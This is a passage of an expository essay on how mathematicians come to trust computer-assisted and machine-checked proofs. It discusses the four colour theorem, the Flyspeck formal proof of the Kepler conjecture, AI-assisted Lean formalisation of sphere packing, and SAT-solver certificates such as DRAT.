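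For machines with four states the answer is thirteen 1s, which Brady and Kopp proved independently around 1980. By Brady's count there are 6,975,757,441 such machines. He cut this to about 550,000 with general arguments applied by computer, then to 5,820 with a program that recognised common kinds of endless loop. For those, he had to watch what the machines did, identify new kinds of loop and write more programs to detect them. He wrote that he had to keep track of "what resembled a large scientific experiment". Kopp's proof left 210 machines that she showed by hand to run for ever.

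De Mol notes that Brady and Kopp spoke of experiments for a different reason from Tymoczko's. They could not predict what the machines would do, and experimenting helped them find the proof. Once Brady had identified a loop, he could show by ordinary reasoning that the machine would never stop. Readers of the published papers are in a weaker position, because the papers omit the code and the hand-made proofs for the last 210 machines. Brady thought it impractical to prove his programs correct and said that independent verification was the only option. Scientists treat experiments in much the same way, so Tymoczko had a point about how other people come to trust such a proof, even though he was wrong about what the proof consists of.

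### Trusting a computer as one trusts memory

Tyler Burge argued in 1998 that even this trust need not be empirical. Suppose a mathematician in the middle of a proof remembers that she has already proved a lemma, a smaller result the proof needs, and carries on without testing her memory. She infers the theorem from the reasoning she remembers, without adding a premise that her memory is reliable. Burge concludes that people are entitled to trust their memory when they reason, unless they have grounds for doubt, and that what they learn in this way is still a priori. He says the same of eyesight when someone reads a diagram. Consulting a thermometer is different because it involves more than reasoning.

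Burge treats Appel and Haken's computer like memory. Duede and Davey, in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, defend him on the grounds that Appel and Haken knew exactly what their program did. At any moment they could in principle have said which case it was on and what stage it had reached. Duede and Davey call such a program *mathematically transparent*. It carries out its authors' reasoning, so they can infer the theorem from that reasoning without the premise that carefully written programs are reliable. If they learned that the computer had malfunctioned, they would lose their entitlement to the result, just as a mathematician would if she learned that her memory was failing.

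Duede and Davey describe the program as checking that 1,834 graphs can be coloured with four colours. It actually tested whether configurations were reducible, which takes longer, but Appel and Haken understood that test just as well. Appel's remark that the computer "was not thinking like a mathematician", and was more successful for that reason, looks more awkward for Burge. But Appel was describing how the machine used its information "in every conceivable way", where a mathematician would have organised the search. A person can still follow each step of a program, even if no person would have chosen it.

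The comparison with memory has another weakness. The mathematician once understood the proof of her lemma, but nobody has ever gone through most of the steps that the computer took. The journal's referees also didn't trust the program by default, and ran an independent one to check it. Duede and Davey reply that tests only establish that a computer is the sort of device that can do our reasoning, and that the reasoning then justifies the theorem. Tymoczko could accept every fact in this reply and still say that the tests are part of the justification. They disagree about how much to include under "justification", and no fact about the reliability of computers would settle that. Mathematicians can decide whether to believe a computer proof without resolving this disagreement.

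### Having less to trust

Konstantine Arkoudas and Selmer Bringsjord agreed with Burge in 2007 that computer proofs can give a priori knowledge. But Burge had also argued that a person can learn a theorem a priori from someone else's word, which they found implausible on its face. They set out instead to show how little one has to trust. Finding many computer proofs takes large amounts of purpose-built software, but checking them does not if the software leaves certificates. Tymoczko's critics and supporters alike had the impression that computer proofs in general depend on such software.

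Arkoudas and Bringsjord argue that checking a formal proof takes only ordinary reasoning, and that a person with unlimited time, paper and patience could do it by following the same rules as a computer. They add that a person cannot directly grasp an equation between two enormous numbers, even if the numbers are identical, but can know it indirectly, as "the proposition established by the proof I just checked". She learns little this way if the statement is all she has to go on. The four colour theorem has an unreadable proof but a statement that a child can follow, so people know what Coq has verified. If the statement were as unreadable as the proof, they would know only that some statement was true.

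The computer scientist John McCarthy proposed this remedy for the four colour theorem long before anyone carried it out. In his *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986), he wrote that a more convincing proof would need more use of the computer, "not less". He wanted a single run of a program, a proof that the theorem is true if the program outputs yes, and a proof checker to check that proof. Gonthier's work in Coq achieved something very close to this, and Arkoudas and Bringsjord cite it as evidence that the method works in practice.

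Gonthier called the validity of a formal proof an objective mathematical fact, but said that the validity of the program that checks it can be "ascertained empirically because it does run on many inputs". So the method still requires the kind of empirical trust that Tymoczko described, but much less has to be trusted in this way. In 1976 mathematicians had to trust a program written for one theorem, whereas now they need to trust a checker that has been used on thousands of other proofs. Arkoudas and Bringsjord add that any remaining doubts, such as whether the logic itself is consistent, have less and less to do with computers.

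### A proof made by people

Long proofs made entirely by people can raise the same problem, so computers are not its source. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups is one example. Groups are the algebraic structures that mathematicians use to describe symmetry, and finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. The classification lists the finite simple groups, and many mathematicians worked for decades to prove that the list is complete.

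The proof is so long that even a simplified version is planned to fill twelve volumes of about 250 pages each. *Last Person Standing* (2009), a blog post about the simplification project, warns that these 3,000 pages will be extremely dense and hard to learn from. It describes Inna Capdeboscq as the youngest of the few people who understood the proof well enough to repair any gap found in it. According to an estimate in the post, within twenty years she would be the only one of them not yet retired.

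*The surveyability of mathematical proof* (Bassler, 2006) proposes a distinction between local and global surveyability, which helps to compare the classification with Appel and Haken's proof. Appel and Haken's proof is globally but not locally surveyable, because readers can grasp why its steps are enough but nobody can check them all. Specialists have worked through the individual parts of the classification, but very few people can grasp the whole. *Three Types of Surveyability of Mathematical Proof* (Lamberov, 2024) adds an intermediate kind, in which a reader takes in elementary steps a group at a time with the help of geometric intuition. The argument for a vertex of degree four works like this, since a reader who pictures the closed loop sees at once why the other chain cannot cross it.

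Specialists or machines can easily divide up the checking of individual steps. Understanding why the parts together prove the theorem is harder to divide, because each specialist may be right about her own part while nobody notices a missing case. In a complete formal proof, the proof assistant's kernel also checks that the parts suffice, because the final theorem must follow from them by the same rules as every other step. People then only have to check that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups lacks this safeguard unless someone formalises it, so it depends on people who still understand it.

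Most mathematicians who use the classification therefore accept it on the word of others. Tymoczko's argument would make their knowledge empirical too, because they cannot survey the proof and have to trust whoever checked it. Paulson says that mathematicians today trust tens of thousands of pages of other people's work, and asks why software should be different. Software is easier to trust in one respect, because anyone can run a checker again on another machine, whereas the people who can repair the classification will retire.

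Trust between mathematicians depends partly on a shared culture, and *Accepted proofs* (2023) asks whether this culture would still affect which proofs are accepted under any supposedly foolproof proof system. It probably would, since people have to agree on which systems to trust and on what a formal statement means. But this requires much less agreement than deciding whether to accept 3,000 pages of argument.

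Tymoczko was therefore right that people can know a theorem is true even if nobody has surveyed its proof, and that their knowledge then depends on something other than following the proof. He was wrong to think that this dependence began with computers, or that it makes the proof itself an experiment.

### Provers that nobody understands

Burge's defence of Appel and Haken depends on their knowing what the program did, so it does not extend to every computer. Burge imagined a mathematical genius whose explanations are too obscure for anyone to follow. If the genius has nearly always been right, people have good inductive grounds for believing the next claim, as they do for believing a weather forecaster with a good record. But they cannot treat the genius's reasoning as their own.

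Duede and Davey argue that neural networks are in the same position as the genius. People understand how training works, and many students have written the procedure. They can also read every weight in the trained network, but they generally cannot say what method it uses to get from an input to an answer. Suppose a mathematician trains a network to tell four-colourable graphs from other graphs, and it makes no mistakes on graphs it has not seen. She then gives it every graph that matters for some theorem, and it classifies them all as four-colourable. She has strong inductive evidence for the theorem, but no proof. Tymoczko's account fits this case much better than it fits the 1976 program, because her belief does rest on the record of an instrument.

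She can do better if the network gives her something to check. If it labels one of the graphs uncolourable and she confirms this by hand, she knows that the theorem is false, however the network found the graph. Duede and Davey also discuss a language model that helped to find a large "cap set", a collection of points in which no three add up to zero in a certain arithmetic. The model wrote programs that generated candidate sets, and the best set had 512 points in eight dimensions, up from the previous record of 496. They say that a mathematician can easily check such a set. This is optimistic for someone working without a computer, because any two points determine the third that would complete a forbidden triple, so a direct check has to go through all 130,816 pairs. A few lines of code, which a person can read, can do that in moments.

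Duede and Davey's main proposal covers proofs that are too long for any person to check. Suppose a language model writes and stores such a proof. If the proof is in a formal language, a transparent program can check it step by step. At any moment someone could say, for example, that the program is on inference 15,435 and is confirming a use of *modus ponens*, the rule that takes us from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". When the program reports no errors, people know that the theorem is true. Their knowledge rests on the checker, so they don't need to understand the model or read its proof. If the model outputs only a claim to have a proof and cannot produce one, people again have to judge the model by its record.

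This argument withstands the objections to Burge better than his own example does, because a small checker is easier to understand than a program written to settle one theorem, and many more people have tested it. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, since the checker establishes only the formal statement it was given. It is also unclear whose knowledge this is. Most people who rely on Lean have never read its kernel. The kernel is transparent to the few who have, and everyone else takes their word for it, as most mathematicians do with the classification of finite simple groups.

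Mathematicians also want more from a proof than the knowledge that a theorem is true. Weatherall and Wolfson, in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that being formalisable is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have epistemic value, that is, to contribute to knowledge or insight. Duede and Davey's narrower claim is only about truth, and within that limit it holds up well. They leave open whether transparent checkers could do the same for claims outside mathematics. A checker needs fixed rules for when a step is correct, and most scientific claims do not come with such rules.

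## The Kepler conjecture

In a 1611 booklet on why snowflakes have six sides, Johannes Kepler described the way gunners stack cannonballs and claimed that no other arrangement could fit more balls into the same container. The cannonball arrangement is called the *face-centred cubic packing*. The Kepler conjecture is that no packing of equal balls fills a larger fraction of space.

The face-centred cubic packing fills π/√18 of space, or about 74 per cent. The packing is made of copies of a cube with a ball centred at each corner and in the middle of each face, so it is enough to calculate the fraction of one cube that the balls fill. If the balls have radius 1, the diagonal of a face measures 4, so each side measures 2√2 and the cube has volume 16√2. The cube contains an eighth of each corner ball and half of each face ball, which add up to four balls with a total volume of 16π/3. Dividing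 this by 16√2 gives π/√18.

Carl Friedrich Gauss knew that no packing whose centres form a regular lattice is denser than the one Kepler proposed, but irregular packings are much harder to rule out. Hales (2024) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that false claims of a proof made the subject toxic for a few years in the 1990s. He and Sam Ferguson announced their proof in August 1998 and hoped a journal would publish it quickly.

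### From infinitely many balls to a finite list

A packing has infinitely many balls, so Hales first reduced the problem to one ball and its nearest neighbours. For discs in the plane, a proof can give each disc the area closer to its centre than to any other centre, then show that no disc fills more of its region than the density of the best packing. The same approach fails for balls because a ball can fill more than 74 per cent of its region. Twelve neighbours can surround a ball so that its region is a regular dodecahedron, of which it fills about 75.5 per cent. Regular dodecahedra do not fit together to fill space, so some regions nearby must be emptier. A proof has to divide up space so that the emptier regions make up for the fuller ones.

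László Fejes Tóth proposed a way of averaging over neighbouring regions in 1953, and was the first to suggest using a computer. Hales built his 1998 proof on a more complicated division of space. He later replaced it with one that Christian Marchal introduced in 2007, which made the text much shorter but the computer calculations longer.

The later version uses a score that is easy to state. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, take balls of radius 1 and look at every neighbour whose centre is at most 2.52 from the centre of a given ball. A neighbour at distance t scores

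(2.52 − t) / 0.52,

so a neighbour that touches the ball scores 1 and one at distance 2.52 scores 0. They prove that the total is never more than 12, and the Kepler conjecture follows from this and some further inequalities. In Kepler's packing every ball touches twelve others, so the total is exactly 12. A ball could have thirteen neighbours in range, but they could not all be very close. If they were all at the same distance, it would have to be at least 2.04.

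Suppose that some cluster scores more than 12. It is enough to consider clusters of at most 15 neighbours. Each cluster gives a planar graph, with a vertex for each neighbour and edges between neighbours that are close together. Hales and his colleagues prove that this graph must be *tame*, meaning that it meets a long list of conditions. A computer lists all the tame graphs by starting with a polygon, dividing its inside into faces in every possible way, and abandoning any attempt that cannot lead to a tame graph.

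So far the plan resembles Appel and Haken's, with a finite list of cases and a computer to eliminate each one. But a graph records only which balls are near each other, and infinitely many positions of the balls might fit it. To eliminate a graph, the proof has to show that none of these positions satisfies all the conditions on distances and angles. The conditions are hard to handle together because they are not linear, so the program replaces each nonlinear quantity with a new variable. For example, suppose x ≥ 2 and x + x² ≤ 3. Writing y for x² gives x ≥ 2, y ≥ 4 and x + y ≤ 3, which is impossible because the first two conditions make x + y at least 6.

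The new system drops most of the connection between x and y, so it allows more than the original. If the looser system has no solution, the original has none either. These looser systems are *linear programs*, which computers can solve quickly. For about half of the graphs, the looser system has a solution. The program then splits the range of some variable in two and tries each part separately, which adds information to each system.

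A linear program without a solution also has a short certificate. For example, x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15, x + y ≤ 6 and x ≥ 5 cannot all hold. Multiplying the second inequality by 1.42 and adding the first cancels the y terms and leaves 2.42x ≤ 11.67, so x is less than 4.83, which contradicts x ≥ 5. Finding the right multipliers for a large system may take an elaborate program, but anyone can check them by multiplying and adding.

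The proof also relies on about a thousand nonlinear inequalities, which Hales and Ferguson proved with *interval arithmetic*, a method that calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose we want to show that x − arctan x is positive for every x from 1 to 2. On that range arctan x lies between 0.78 and 1.11, so the difference is at least 1 − 1.11 = −0.11, which doesn't prove that it is positive. This bound is too low because it combines the smallest x with the largest arctangent, which occur at opposite ends of the range. Splitting the range at 1.5 solves the problem, with one calculation covering every x in each half. Since arctan 1.5 is less than 0.99, the difference is at least 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 on the left half, and it is at least 1.5 − 1.11 = 0.39 on the right half.

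Many of the inequalities in the proof have six variables, one for each edge of a tetrahedron. Halving all six ranges produces 64 boxes, and each may need halving again. To reduce the number of boxes, the programs also use the slopes of the functions to get tighter estimates. Some of the functions come very close to zero, however, and the programs spend most of their time near those points.

### Twelve referees

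The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to a panel of twelve referees. Most of the review took place in a three-year seminar at Eötvös University in Budapest. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009) quotes the editors' published account. The referees tested many specific claims and found them "essentially correct in every case tested". They had "a strong degree of conviction" that the approach was sound, but they could not check every step. The proof consisted largely of inequalities "having little internal structure", joined by a complicated tree of cases.

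The programs were harder still to review. Counts vary, but Hales's own programs came to well over 50,000 lines in Java, C++, Mathematica and other languages. Ferguson wrote separate versions of many calculations in another 137,000 lines of C, much of it duplicated. This let Hales and Ferguson compare results and catch bugs. But the referees only glanced at the 2,000 lines of Java that listed the tame graphs, where an error could have left out the graph of a real counterexample.

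The referees eventually quit from exhaustion. The *Annals* printed an abridged version in 2005, and *Discrete and Computational Geometry* devoted an issue to the full proof in 2006, nearly eight years after Hales and Ferguson submitted it. The *Annals* editors also issued a policy on computer-assisted proofs. They would examine how authors had guarded against errors, but "the computer part may not be checked line-by-line".

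Tymoczko's word "experiment" suits the review of Hales's proof better than it suits Appel and Haken's program. The referees checked a sample of the steps, found them sound and inferred that the rest probably were too. That is good evidence, but it is inductive.

### Flyspeck

Hales decided to bypass the referees with a formal proof. He announced the project in January 2003 and named it Flyspeck, from the initials of "Formal Proof of Kepler". The team, based mainly in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi, finished in 2014, and its official account has 22 authors. Hales estimates that the project took 20 work-years and produced about half a million lines of proof scripts.

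Much of that work went into rewriting the mathematics. For most of the project, Hales found each week that improving the proof would advance the formalisation more than translating the existing text. He adopted Marchal's division of space and replaced planar graphs with the hypermaps that Gonthier had used for the four colour theorem. The formal proof therefore verifies the conjecture and the new argument for it. As Hales and colleagues point out, it does not show that the 1998 proof or its code is free of errors.

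The team divided the formal proof into four parts, three of them computations:

| Part | Proof assistant | Size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the proof | HOL Light | about 300 pages | about 5 hours |
| Tame graphs | Isabelle | 18,762 graphs, from about 2 billion partial and complete ones | a few hours |
| Linear programs | HOL Light | 43,078 | about 15 hours |
| Nonlinear inequalities | HOL Light | nearly 1,000, split into more than 23,000 | about 5,000 processor-hours |

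Checking the nonlinear inequalities took so much processor time because HOL Light did all the arithmetic by logical inference instead of using the processor's floating-point operations, which are faster but less trustworthy. With 32 cores running in parallel on a rented cloud system, it took less than a week. A group at Radboud University repeated the calculation on other machines and got the same results.

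No single program has checked the whole proof. The HOL Light session that verified the text and the linear programs produced a theorem of the form "if the nonlinear inequalities hold and the list of tame graphs is complete, then the Kepler conjecture is true". Other work established both conditions, and people have to trust the steps that connect that work to the theorem.

The list of tame graphs is the more delicate case because nobody could simply copy its proof from Isabelle to HOL Light. Isabelle can translate its formulas into an ordinary programming language, run them and accept the answer as a theorem, but HOL Light's kernel does not allow this. Someone therefore translated the statement and all its definitions into HOL Light by hand, and the team assumed the statement there without proof. The translation involves no mathematical reasoning, and both systems took their list of graphs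 from the same file, but Hales still calls the translation the weakest link in the project.

The nonlinear inequalities came from many separate HOL Light sessions. The team collected them with a modified version of HOL Light that accepts a theorem from another session if the MD5 hash of the theorem, its definitions and its axioms matches. An MD5 hash is a short string calculated from a longer text. Two texts are extremely unlikely to have the same hash by accident, but programmers have known since 2004 how to construct such pairs deliberately, so this step protects against mistakes much better than against fraud. That matters a little because Mark Adams, who planned the audit of the project, argued that an auditor has to assume malicious intent. Adams also replayed the main part of the proof in a separate system, HOL Zero, which accepted it too. This confirms the work of HOL Light's kernel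 but not the hand translation.

### Errors in the original

People found the largest gap before any kernel had checked the argument, while they were writing a detailed plan for the formal proof, called the blueprint. A central estimate rested on an incomplete step. Hales and colleagues describe the gap in their 2009 revision, which appeared in print in 2010.

The estimate concerns regions on a sphere around the central ball, and Hales had worked it out for regions bounded by a simple polygon. Some regions have more complicated boundaries, for example when a separate triangle of vertices lies inside them. In such cases he slid the separate piece around the sphere until it joined the rest of the boundary, which changed neither of the quantities in the estimate. But he had not considered that a ball in the moving piece might first bump into a ball hidden on the far side of an edge. The repair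 takes thirteen pages and four cases. It proves Hales's claim by showing that the two balls never collide, because the region between them always keeps them apart.

The revision also lists about three pages of smaller corrections. Many are misprints, such as 0.2274 for 0.02274, and one restores the definition of a constant that was missing from the published version. A few are mathematical. In one lemma, Hales had claimed for each half of a cluster a bound that his earlier theorem did not give, and the correction needs several new computer calculations.

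Tobias Nipkow and Gertrud Bauer proved in Isabelle that the list of tame graphs was complete. They also found that at most 2,771 of the original 5,128 graphs were needed, because the rest were duplicates or not tame. (The later proof uses a different definition of "tame" and has a longer list.) Formalisation also exposed a bug in how the Java program handled symmetry. The original calculation never ran the faulty lines, but the bug caused an early draft of the new proof to miss two graphs. By the end of the project, the team had corrected hundreds of small errors.

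The referees were therefore right that the proof was essentially correct, although they missed a real gap in it. A kernel would have rejected the step, but people found the gap first because they had to spell out everything a kernel requires.

### Reading the formal statement

The audit that Adams describes includes running the scripts, looking for unapproved axioms and examining how the system displays its theorems. Any trained user can do most of that. Mathematical knowledge is needed mainly for the statement check, and the Flyspeck team designed its theorem to make this easy. In words, the formal statement is:

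For every packing V there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1, the number of points of V inside a ball of radius r around the origin is at most πr³/√18 + cr².

The statement expresses Kepler's claim about density as a bound on the number of ball centres in a container. V is the set of centres of balls of radius 1. Each ball has volume 4π/3 and the container has volume 4πr³/3, so N balls fill N/r³ of it. Dividing the bound by r³ gives a density of at most π/√18 + c/r, and c/r approaches zero as the container grows. The term containing c is needed because some balls near the edge stick out of the container. The condition r ≥ 1 is needed because a tiny container around the centre of one ball holds one point, while the bound is almost zero.

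The reader then has to check what the words mean in HOL Light. A packing is a set in which any two points less than 2 apart are the same point. If someone had typed 3 instead of 2, the theorem would still be true, but weaker than Kepler's. Hales and colleagues print a theorem that specifies the other terms. The distance between two points is the square root of the sum of the squared differences of their coordinates. The square root of a non-negative number x is the non-negative number whose square is x. The number π is the one for which π/4 differs from 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − … ± 1/(2n + 1) by at most 1/(2n + 3), for every n. The printed theorem specifies the size only of finite sets, so a careful reader will also notice that a bounded container can hold only finitely many centres.

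All this fits on about a page, and someone with a first course in university mathematics could work through it in an afternoon. Hales writes that the team took care to keep volumes out of the statement because volume has a long formal definition. π would also have cancelled if the container had been a cube.

### Dimensions 8 and 24

The packing problem can be posed in any number of dimensions. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska solved it in dimension 8, where the best packing, known as E₈, fills π⁴/384 of space, or about 25 per cent. Her proof has no long list of cases like Hales's. Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies had shown in 2003 how to get an upper limit on the density from any suitable function f. The function must be zero or negative at distances of 1 or more from the origin, and its Fourier transform, which describes f as a mixture of waves, must never be negative. Viazovska constructed a "magic"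 function for which the limit equals the density of E₈. She and several colleagues then solved dimension 24 in a similar way.

In March 2024 she and Sidharth Hariharan, then a student, began to formalise the dimension 8 proof in Lean with other volunteers. By early 2026 the team had a detailed blueprint and about 20,000 lines of code. Then Gauss, an AI system made by Math, Inc., completed the proof in five days. Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026) report in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* that this brought the code to 80,000 lines, and that a further pass cut it to 60,000.

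Formalizing the proof for dimension 24 took two weeks, according to *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI*, an announcement from her university, EPFL. Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. told Scientific American that Gauss received only the research paper and turned it into about 120,000 lines of code. EPFL reports more than 200,000 lines, and Math, Inc. (2026) reports about 200,000 in the released code, down from a peak of 500,000, so the larger figures may include dimension 8.

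Gauss's five days and Flyspeck's 20 work-years are not directly comparable, because the two jobs were different. Flyspeck had to verify enormous calculations, and its members built much of the library of geometry that they needed. Gauss started in dimension 8 from two years of human work, including all the main definitions, and in dimension 24 it could build on the finished dimension 8 proof. Still, formalisation has become much faster. Later in 2026 Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, finished a project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days and some fourteen million lines of Lean, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026).

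The team's reaction was mixed. Jeremy Avigad, in *Mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026), writes that Hariharan looked pale when he brought the news. The team had welcomed help from AI companies, and its account on the Lean community site describes its amazement when Gauss filled 30 gaps in the proof in 2025, including an integral the team had been stuck on for months. The company behind Gauss then fell silent for over two months. Avigad borrows the phrase "drive-by proving" to describe what followed. Nobody had doubted Viazovska's theorem, and the team wanted to understand her argument better and build a library that others could use.

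Gauss served those aims less well. Its code is repetitive, some of its proofs run to hundreds of lines, and others establish facts as trivial as 4 = 2 + 2. Hariharan and colleagues are still investigating how closely the machine's proof follows the one they had planned. In Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 필즈상 프로젝트 증명 5일 만에 끝내… 머리 복잡해진 수학계* (2026), a Korean newspaper report, team member Seewoo Lee complained that when an AI system completes everything automatically, people lose the chance to learn the proof by working through it.

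The statement check was less affected, because people had written the definitions before Gauss began. It takes the reader more work than the check for the Kepler conjecture did. The Lean theorem is that the largest density of any packing in dimension 8 equals the density of the E₈ packing. The reader has to check the definitions of volume, of density as a limit over larger and larger containers, and of the E₈ lattice, and confirm that each ball's radius is half the minimum distance between centres. These definitions take up a few dozen of the 60,000 lines.

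### The four questions

Anyone can confirm in an afternoon that the Flyspeck theorem states Kepler's conjecture. The checking of the steps was less tidy than for the four colour theorem, because two proof assistants shared the work and a person copied one statement between them. Hales thinks somebody could now remove this weakness. Experiments in 2018 suggested that HOL Light could check the list of tame graphs itself in about 3,000 hours. Until someone does this, the Kepler conjecture is slightly less secure than the four colour theorem, though far more secure than it was when the referees gave up.

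A determined reader could get through the proof's 300 pages of text, but not its 43,078 linear programs or its 23,000 inequalities in up to six variables. The sphere-packing theorem in dimension 8, by contrast, has both a proof that specialists can read from beginning to end, in Viazovska's paper, and a formal proof that nobody has fully read. Mathematicians can use the paper to understand why the theorem is true and the Lean code to be confident that the proof is correct.

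Hales's proof gives some insight into why Kepler was right. The limit of 12 on the total score makes precise the idea that a ball can gain an extra neighbour only by pushing others away, and Hales has used it to settle two other open problems about packings. The thousand nonlinear inequalities are much less instructive. Hales says that he had extraordinary freedom in choosing them, that the collection is in no sense the best possible, and that the formal proof uses an entirely different set from the 1998 version. If another list would have done just as well, no particular inequality can be the reason the theorem is true. Viazovska's function does give such a reason in dimension 8, but nobody has found a similar function for dimension 3.

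## The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem and other proofs by SAT solver

In Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, the computer completed an argument that takes 300 pages to set out. Mathematicians who use SAT solvers often write much less, because they turn a problem into one long logical formula and a program does almost everything else. Their best-known result answers a question about *Pythagorean triples*, which are sets of three whole numbers a, b and c such that a² + b² = c². For example, 3, 4 and 5 form a triple because 9 + 16 = 25. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to settle whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple has all three numbers in one colour.

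By 2015 Joshua Cooper and Ralph Overstreet had found such a colouring for the numbers up to 7,664, but nobody knew whether all the whole numbers could be coloured this way. In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 have a suitable colouring but the numbers from 1 to 7,825 do not. A suitable colouring of all the whole numbers would include one of the first 7,825, so the answer to Graham's question is no.

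A computer can check in a second that a colouring of the first 7,824 numbers works. Proving that no colouring works for the first 7,825 requires ruling out every colouring, and the number of colourings has 2,356 digits.

### Two clauses for each triple

The encoding gives each number a variable that is true if the number is red and false if it is blue. The triple 3, 4, 5 then produces two *clauses*, which are conditions joined by "or":

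- x₃ or x₄ or x₅
- not x₃ or not x₄ or not x₅

The first clause fails only if all three numbers are blue, and the second only if all three are red. The first 7,825 numbers contain 9,472 triples, so the formula has 18,944 clauses. The formula can be satisfied exactly when a suitable colouring exists.

The team then made the formula smaller. The number 3 belongs to only one triple, 3, 4, 5. Once the other numbers are coloured, we can always give 3 the opposite colour to 4, so the team dropped that triple. Dropping a triple can leave another number with only one triple, so they repeated the step until it removed nothing more, which left 7,336 triples. They also fixed the number 2,520 as red. They could do this because swapping red and blue throughout a suitable colouring gives another suitable colouring.

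### A million cases

A SAT solver guesses a value for a variable and follows the consequences. If every part of a clause but one is false, the remaining part must be true. When the guesses lead to a contradiction, the solver works out which of them caused it and adds a new clause that forbids that combination, which is called *learning* a clause. This method works well when a short argument can refute the formula and badly when none exists.

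Heule and colleagues therefore used a method called *cube-and-conquer*, dividing the problem into cases until each had a short refutation. A case, or *cube*, fixes the colours of a few numbers. If we split on a number a, and then on b only when a is blue, we get three cubes: a red; a blue and b red; a blue and b blue. A separate program chose where to split by trying each colour for a number and measuring how much this shortened the remaining clauses.

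The first round of splitting produced a million cubes, each fixing between 12 and 49 numbers. A second round divided these into billions of smaller ones. The splitting took 21,900 processor-hours and the solving took 13,200. Together that is about four years on a single processor, but 800 processors finished in about two days.

The rule for choosing splits greatly affected the running time. With the program's standard settings, the team estimated the job would take 300,000 hours. Heule adjusted the settings by hand and cut this by almost a factor of ten. Readers don't need to know why the new settings worked to trust the result, because the choice of splits affects how long the computation takes but not whether the answer is correct.

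### How to check a certificate

The learned clauses, listed in order, make up the certificate. A small formula with two variables shows how a checker uses them:

1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a or b
4. not a or not b

Each of the four ways to choose a and b breaks one clause. A solver could certify this with two more lines:

5. a
6. the empty clause

To check line 5, the program assumes that a is false. Clause 1 then forces b to be true, which breaks clause 2. So a must be true, and the program adds line 5 to the formula. Line 6 is the empty clause, which has no parts, so nothing can make it true, and any formula that implies it has no solution. To check line 6, the program starts from line 5, which makes a true. Clause 3 then forces b to be true, which breaks clause 4. The program has shown, without guessing at any step, that the formula has no solution.

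Heule and colleagues wrote their certificates in a format called DRAT, which allows two other kinds of line. The first deletes clauses that the solver no longer needs. This saves memory and is safe, because removing a condition never makes a formula harder to satisfy. The second adds a clause that does not follow from the formula but leaves at least one solution if there were any. Suppose that the only clause is "a or b". The clause "a" does not follow, because b might be true instead. But if a is false in a solution, we can make it true and still have a solution. Before accepting such a line, the checker looks at every clause containing "not a" and confirms that some other part of the clause would keep it true after the change. Mathematicians do the same when they write "without loss of generality". Fixing 2,520 as red is an example, although it takes some ingenuity to express in DRAT.

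A newer format, LRAT, also lists the earlier clauses that each line needs, so the checker can go straight to them. In the example, line 5 lists clauses 1 and 2, and line 6 lists clauses 5, 3 and 4.

The checker also has to confirm that the cubes cover every case, and it can use the same method. In the earlier example, a colouring outside all three cubes would have to satisfy "not a", "a or not b" and "a or b", where "true" means red. The first clause makes a false, the second then makes b false, and this breaks the third, so no such colouring exists.

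The million certificates took up almost 200 terabytes, or 14 terabytes after compression, which was still too much to share. The team instead published a 68-gigabyte file listing the cubes. Anyone can use it to regenerate the certificates in about 13,000 processor-hours and check them in another 16,000. Readers don't have to split the problem themselves, but they still have to solve the cubes, so the published file is not quite a certificate in the usual sense.

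### From the formula to the theorem

A checker establishes only that a formula has no solution, so someone still has to show that this proves the theorem. That is easy for Pythagorean triples, because the program that writes the formula is 19 lines long and a person can read it. Luís Cruz-Filipe and two colleagues also formalised the whole argument in Coq. *Formally Verifying the Solution to the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem* covers the original encoding, the simplified one, the division into cubes and the refutation of 1,000,001 formulas, one for each cube and one to show that the cubes cover every case.

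Other encodings are much harder to trust. Paul Erdős asked whether every large enough set of points in the plane, no three on a line, must contain the corners of an empty convex polygon with a given number of sides. Empty means that no other points of the set lie inside it. By 2008, mathematicians knew that the smallest number of points that guarantees an empty hexagon lay between 30 and 1,717. Heule and Scheucher (2024) proved in *Happy Ending* that it is 30.

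The variables in a SAT formula can only be true or false, so Heule and Scheucher ignored the points' coordinates. For every three points, taken from left to right, they recorded only whether the third lies above or below the line through the first two. Thirty points give 4,060 such facts, and together these determine which points lie inside which triangles. For example, suppose that a, b and c are in order from left to right, with c above the line ab, and that a fourth point p lies horizontally between a and b. Then p is inside the triangle exactly when it is above the line ab and below the line ac.

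Six points form an empty convex hexagon if all 20 triangles among them are empty. The direct encoding needs one long clause for each of the 593,775 ways to choose six points, and Heule and Scheucher estimated that solving it would take about 1,000 years of processor time. They then worked out why the solver was discarding some of the conditions about triangles. In a convex hexagon abcdef, only the triangle ace has to be empty. If there are points inside the triangle abc, we can replace b with the one nearest to the line ac. The hexagon is still convex, and the new triangle at that corner is empty. Doing the same at d and f gives an empty hexagon. This idea and several others cut the processor time to about two years.

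These shortcuts made the formula easier to solve but its connection with geometry harder to see. Subercaseaux, Nawrocki and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of the Empty Hexagon Number*, proved the connection in Lean. They had to show that any 30 points without an empty hexagon would give values that satisfy every clause, because a wrong extra clause could rule out a genuine counterexample. They didn't need the converse. If the encoding had left out a clause by mistake, the formula would only have been easier to satisfy, and a refutation would still prove the theorem.

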